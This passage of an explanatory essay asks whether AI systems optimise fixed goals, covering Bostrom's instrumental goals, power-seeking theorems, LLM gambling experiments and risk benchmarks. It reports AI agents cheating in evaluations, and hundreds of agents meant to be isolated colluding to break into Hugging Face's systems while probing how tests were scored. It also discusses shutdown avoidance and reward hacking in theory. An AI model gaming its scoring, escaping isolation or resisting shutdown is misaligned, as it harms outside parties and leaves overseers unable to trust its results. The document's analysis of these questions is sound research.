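Later results have varied with the questionnaire. In 2008, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse used a new scale and found no link between maximising and lower life satisfaction. Other studies have linked maximising to optimism and higher life satisfaction. These studies measured attitudes and feelings, not starting salaries, so they don't test the 20% figure.

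The results make more sense when researchers separate having high standards, searching through many alternatives, and finding decisions difficult. High standards have shown little connection with unhappiness, while the other two have shown much stronger connections. In 2016, Cheek and Schwartz proposed measuring the goal of getting the best separately from the strategy of searching exhaustively. Hughes and Scholer reported in 2017 that, among people with high standards, those who kept searching through the alternatives had more negative feelings during a decision task.

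This fits Simon's original idea better than the labels "maximiser" and "satisficer" do. His satisficer can set her minimum as high as she likes, provided she stops when an option meets it. A student who insists on an excellent job and accepts the first one she finds is a satisficer by his definition, although she might score highly on some of the questionnaires.

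## Do AI systems optimise the goals they are given?

With people, we rarely know for certain which goal they are pursuing. The designer or user of an AI system can write its goal down, so it should be easier to check whether the system pursues it. Many writers assume that a very capable system would, which combines three claims:

- The system behaves as if it were maximising something.
- The thing it maximises is the goal that someone gave it.
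- Both descriptions fit better as the system becomes more capable.

Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot want clean floors, and during training they reward the robot whenever its sensor detects no dust. The robot may learn to cover the sensor. It then maximises something, but it doesn't maximise cleanliness, and a cleverer robot might just cover the sensor sooner. A clumsy robot that wanders about and sometimes picks up dust may not maximise anything worth naming. (As with the laptop owner, we could always invent a goal that fits whatever the robot does.)

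### Predicting an agent from its goal

Much of the thinking about highly capable AI starts from an agent with a definite final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and argues that almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal, including calculating the digits of pi for ever. We therefore can't assume that a very intelligent machine would care about what people care about.

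We might still be able to predict what an AI system would do, because some things are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources. For example, a machine that calculates pi could calculate more digits with more computers, and it has to stay switched on to keep calculating.

Even a modest goal might not limit what such a machine does. Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximiser that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking that it hasn't miscounted. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1 in 100, and each check makes it ten times smaller. The tenth check then raises the chance of success by less than one in 100 billion. An agent with other uses for its time would have stopped long before, because it could gain more by doing something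 else, but an agent with only this goal gives up nothing by checking again. A satisficer that needed to be only 99.9% sure would stop after one check.

Bostrom allows for intelligent agents that are not perfectly consistent. He says that an agent may do well to keep some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them, because making them coherent takes effort. It might even delete part of its final goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. His predictions depend on the agent being good at finding means to its ends, and on those ends staying roughly the same for long enough to matter.

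### Why would the goal stay the same?

The blogger nostalgebraist questioned that last condition in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.) He noticed that writers on AI safety tend to picture such a system as a set of skills inside a "wrapper". The wrapper contains one final goal and decides which skills to use for it, and nothing the skills produce can change that goal.

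In this picture, a system's ability comes entirely from its skills. A system that plays chess well does so because it is good at finding winning moves, and a goal of making paperclips doesn't help it find them. People also have powerful general skills, but they have no wrapper keeping their goals fixed. Their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why training should produce a wrapper in machines. He thinks the answer matters because a system without one might have moral doubts, as he does, and might listen to arguments.

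A common answer is that an agent has a reason to protect its goal, because it will achieve less of what it wants now if that goal changes. Nostalgebraist accepts this argument, but it explains only why a system would keep a wrapper once it had one.

A better defence of the fixed-goal picture is that shifting goals tend to settle. Suppose an agent wants to fill a warehouse on odd days and empty it on even days. It spends all its effort undoing its own work. On any given day, it would do better to make that day's goal permanent, and on both odd and even days it might prefer a permanently half-full warehouse to this wasted effort. Agents that settle on a goal will also get more done, so they will have more influence on the world than agents that don't.

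This argument is strongest when the goals conflict directly. It is weaker for someone who studies music in her twenties and medicine in her thirties, because she undoes very little of her earlier work. The argument also requires the agent to notice the waste and be able to change itself. A later commenter on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* thinks that any such pull towards a fixed goal is tiny compared with the pull towards goals that people actively specify. He adds that the same reasoning would show that people are automatically strategic, but they aren't, as Salamon's would-be comedian illustrates.

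The comparison with people doesn't settle the question, because people can't edit their own minds and nobody trains them for millions of rounds to finish tasks. A system also doesn't need one permanent goal to seek money or computing power. Those would be useful for whatever goal it had next, so a system with changing goals could still compete with people for resources, though it might be easier to persuade it to stop.

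### What the power-seeking theorems leave unproved

Several researchers have tried to prove that capable AI systems would seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims that such a proof might establish: that power would help agents with many different goals, that agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that people permanently lose control of their future. Only the last would be a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

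Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 showing that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among the possible outcomes, the best policy keeps more options open. Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or it can enter a room and settle in any of four corners. If we shuffle five different rewards among these five outcomes, being switched off gets the highest reward in only one shuffle in five, so a robot that maximises reward would avoid being switched off in the other four.

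Thorstad answers by imagining a place called Dreamland, which the robot can enter but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If we replace the off switch with a Dreamland of 20 places, the highest reward falls there in 20 shuffles out of 24. The counting argument then implies that most robots would enter Dreamland, which would be an easy solution to the problem. It is more natural to say that a clever robot would treat all 20 places as much the same. But then we can't use the number of outcomes to predict what the robot will do, including whether it will resist being switched off.

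Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an earlier theorem about an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe. Suppose nothing that happens in our region can change the agent's utility by more than 10. If it could gain 15 elsewhere by using our resources, and has no better plan, it will take them. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. The danger comes from the low value the agent places on our region, and the theorem gives no reason to expect designers to choose a low value.

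These objections show that the theorems don't prove the danger, but they don't show that designers will avoid it. Designers may want a system to care about people and still fail to build one. Thorstad also notes that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, but a system that can identify wrong acts may still commit them.

Both theorems are about agents that follow the best possible policy for their rewards. Thorstad mentions doubts about whether AI systems optimise in this way but sets them aside. Those doubts are important for limited agents, because a system that has learned the rule "stop when someone tells you to" may follow it without comparing the value of stopping with the value of going on.

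### Six models at a slot machine

Researchers can test whether real systems optimise by giving them a choice with a known best answer. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a simulated slot machine. (A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text how to produce text of its own.) Each game began with $100, and in every round the model could bet or stop. A bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake, so the average loss on each dollar was

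$$1 - 0.3 \times 3 = 0.10$$

A player who cares only about average winnings should stop before the first bet.

Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose a stake between $5 and $100. The games used 32 different sets of instructions.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt when it chose the stake | Average loss when it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $17 |
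| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $60 |

Part of the difference is automatic, because nobody can lose $100 in fewer than ten $10 bets, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. Lee and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with three of the models, in which a model either had to stake a set maximum every round or could stake anything up to that maximum. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stake, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum, although they usually staked less per round.

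A further experiment with LLaMA shows where the trouble starts:

| Rule for the stake | Bankrupt | Average stake | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% | $68 | 1.0 |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 1.9 |
| Chosen every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 15.9 |

LLaMA went bankrupt most often when it staked the least, because it kept playing. When it had to stake $70, it placed no bet in 39% of games and usually stopped after losing a bet. When it could pick a new stake each round, it always bet again after its first loss. Across all six models, the share of the balance at stake rose by 58% after a single loss when models could choose their stake, but by only 10% when they couldn't. A rise of about 10% happens automatically when a $10 bet follows a $10 loss, because the balance is smaller. The models that could choose look like the casino visitor who plans to leave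 after his first loss and then tries to win his money back.

Many of the instructions gave the models no goal, so going bankrupt isn't always a failure to pursue a stated one. The instruction to maximise reward is a more direct test. At the slot machine, models that could choose their stake went bankrupt more often with this instruction than without it. Some instructions also left out the odds, and including them helped a little. In the four models that Lee and colleagues checked, prompts with three added instructions led to bankruptcy in 28% of games if they included both the chance of winning and the payout, and in 36% otherwise.

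A more explicit instruction, which stated that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximise expected value, helped much more. Lee and colleagues tested it on five models with a maximum stake of $70. On average, the gap in bankruptcy rates between models that chose their stake and models given a fixed stake fell from 22 percentage points to 8. When the models could choose their stake, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma. Two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction.

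The instruction contained the answer, so the result doesn't show that the models could work it out for themselves. Even with the instruction, LLaMA went bankrupt in 47% of games, compared with 82% without it. Difficulty with the arithmetic can't be the only cause of these bankruptcies, because LLaMA had been given the answer.

### Targets that move

In a second task, the models could take their money and leave or choose one of three losing investments. In one version, the investments included a 50% chance of getting back 1.8 times the stake and a 10% chance of getting back nine times the stake. Both lose 10% on average. When Lee and colleagues told the models to set their own target, bankruptcy rose from 18.6–18.8% to 35.7–35.8%. The instruction to maximise reward made almost no difference here, even though the models were shown the odds.

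Models varied widely around the average. The bankruptcy rate rose from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o mini and from 6% to 33% for GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed at 11% for Gemma.

A target can make gambling sensible. Suppose a model has $100 and is told to finish with at least $150. If it leaves, it will miss the target. If it stakes $70 on the 50% gamble, it has an even chance of finishing the round with $156. An agent whose only goal was to reach $150 would take the bet, while one trying to maximise the average amount it finishes with would leave. Some of the extra bankruptcies may therefore come from models pursuing the target they were given.

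That defence works only if the model stops when it reaches the target. Lee and colleagues found that models with the target instruction raised their stated target during play in 25% to 37% of games. Some raised it after reaching it. A model that does this isn't using its target to decide when to stop, so efficient pursuit of the target can't explain its losses.

Lee and colleagues also looked inside LLaMA and Gemma, whose internal workings are public. They compared each model's internal activity in bold and cautious rounds. When they added the difference to the model's activity while it was deciding, it staked a larger share of its money, and when they removed it, the share fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. Adding another pattern, which helped to predict how boldly the model would bet, had no effect on the stake. So even with full access to a system, finding a signal that predicts its behaviour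 isn't the same as finding what causes it, and neither is the same as finding its goal.

### Do newer models choose better?

The six models in the gambling study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Lee and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Studies of simpler gambles include newer models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often each model chose a gamble over a sure amount:

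| Model | Gamble worth more on average | Gamble worth less on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o mini, which also played the slot machine, took more than half of the bad gambles. The newer models refused almost all of them. GPT-5 nano, a small model, did best, so the improvement doesn't depend on size alone.

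Newer models haven't always been more cautious. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared four older OpenAI models. When every option was a loss, GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. An agent that maximised expected value would have gambled in a quarter of those choices.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested several leading models and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro consistently chose bets at or near the highest expected value. It also gives preliminary evidence that models became more consistent by reusing one exact procedure, typically calculating the expected value of each bet and taking the highest. In these tasks, some current systems therefore seem to optimise by explicit calculation rather than just behaving as if they were optimising.

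Opus 5, another leading model, was much more averse to risk, and its choices depended more on the subject of the gamble. This doesn't make it a worse optimiser, because an agent can maximise expected utility and still avoid risk. If an agent's utility for money is the square root of the amount, it prefers a sure $45 (utility 6.7) to an even chance of $100 or nothing (expected utility 5), although the gamble pays $50 on average. An agent may also reasonably treat a bet with money differently from a bet with lives. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Opus 5 responded to differences in what was at stake and to moral rules against particular actions. Capable systems can therefore differ in what they seem to value, even when the arithmetic is easy.

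These tests show what models do when they are given the options and odds and the calculation takes a few lines, so they resemble roulette more than Savage's picnic. The choices are also separate, whereas models playing the slot machine could chase a loss they had just made. A model that refuses a single bad bet may still behave badly in a long game, so the newer results don't show that the problem has gone away.

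*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, divides models' errors on longer tasks into bias and variance. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would make the same kind of mistake each time, which is bias. If its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, which is variance, it isn't steadily pursuing any goal. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the errors when models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the task, but in several cases larger models were less consistent in their mistakes than smaller ones.

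A model can become more reliable overall even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, variance's share of the error rises from 20% to 50% while the total error falls from 10 to 2. The finding still counts against the simple view that more capable systems fail only by pursuing the wrong goal too well.

### Changing method as the problem grows

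A system that doesn't always optimise might still think efficiently. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) claim in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that resource rationality emerges in models that write out long chains of reasoning, even though nobody rewards them for saving effort. They gave four models a puzzle in which two of several on-off switches control a light according to a known rule. Each model saw a record of trials and had to find the pair.

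A model can check one pair of switches at a time against all the trials, which requires little memory. Or it can go through the trials one by one and rule out every pair that doesn't fit, which means keeping track of all the remaining pairs. With three switches there are three pairs, and with 16 there are 120. The models mostly checked one pair at a time on the smallest puzzles, and moved towards ruling pairs out as the number of switches grew. The two models trained specifically to reason remained almost perfectly accurate.

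The exception was a group of rules under which the light depends on whether the two switches match. Under these rules, the DeepSeek models changed method less often, and the Qwen models hardly ever did. Hu and colleagues say that changing less often was also efficient here, because each trial rules out fewer pairs.

The arithmetic doesn't support this in a simple case. Suppose there are 16 switches, eight are on in each trial, and each of the 120 pairs is equally likely to be the one that controls the light. If the light needs both switches in the pair to be on, a trial leaves 28 possible pairs when the light is on and 92 when it is off, or about 77 on average. If the light comes on only when the two switches differ, a trial leaves 64 or 56 pairs, or about 60 on average. The average trial therefore rules out more pairs under the second rule.

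The record is harder to keep under the matching rule, though. When the light needs both switches and is on, the model can cross out every switch that is off. Under the matching rule, it can never cross out an individual switch and has to remember a scattered set of pairs. The models may therefore have had a good reason to keep checking pairs one at a time, but that reason would have to be the difficulty of remembering the pairs, which Hu and colleagues didn't measure separately.

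This is the old difficulty with resource rationality, under which both changing method and keeping the same one count as efficient. The number of pairs and the number of trials also predicted the choice of method only weakly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16 (a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement over guessing from the average). Some of that weakness may come from measurement error, because the methods were classified by another AI model, which correctly classified 86% of a test set that people had labelled.

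A simpler explanation is that training taught the models which method gets the right answer. Checking 120 pairs one at a time gives many chances for mistakes, so a model rewarded only for accuracy could learn to switch methods on large puzzles without weighing effort. The models also wrote more on larger puzzles, but a program that used the same method every time would do that too.

To test the claim properly, researchers could have a model solve the same puzzles by each method and record its errors and the length of its reasoning. They could then penalise longer reasoning, as Krueger and colleagues charged people for uncovering payoffs. As the penalty rises, a resource-rational model should move towards the shorter method where doing so loses the least accuracy. The present results show that models adapt their methods to the problem. Resource rationality requires this, but adaptation alone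 falls well short of the best use of limited resources.

### Pursuing the score

Reports from 2026 give the impression that AI systems can pursue a goal persistently, although the gambling results might suggest they are too erratic to do so. In June, METR, which tests AI systems, described cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in its evaluations. In August, it reported that during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

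The attack was persistent, organised and far outside the task. An agent that took the first good-enough answer, or lost track of what it was doing, probably couldn't have carried it out. But by METR's account, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, which doesn't suggest that they were pursuing the goal their testers had in mind.

The testers wanted to find out how skilled the agents were, and used the score as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that skill. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing a test by honest work and a 90% chance by finding out how the scorer works. If it wants the highest score, it will study the scorer, and greater skill will make it more dangerous. If it wants the testers to learn the truth about its skills, it will do the honest work, since passing the other way tells them little, and greater skill will make it more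 useful.

The agents may not have been maximising the score either. About 500 of the 1,200 didn't join the attack, although they may have had different tasks or opportunities. Cheating can also be a heuristic. If training often rewarded an agent for looking at how a test works, it may have learned to do so whenever a test is hard, just as people learn to trust an official letterhead. It would then keep doing so even when this no longer raised its score.

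Thorstad distinguishes what a system is rewarded for in training from what, if anything, it learns to optimise internally. Developers choose the reward but have no direct control over what the system learns from it. A system that earns high scores may have learned to optimise its score, to optimise its performance on the task, or to follow habits that happened to score well.

Observing an agent in one setting doesn't show whether it is maximising its score, cheating out of habit or pursuing the task itself, but developers can change an agent's setting more freely than a person's. They could offer it a task where cheating takes more effort than honest work and gains nothing. An agent that maximised its score with the least effort would work honestly, while one with a habit of cheating would probably still look for a way round the test. Developers could also tell the agent that nobody will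 record a score. If it believed them and still did the task just as carefully, that would be some evidence that it had learned to pursue the task itself.
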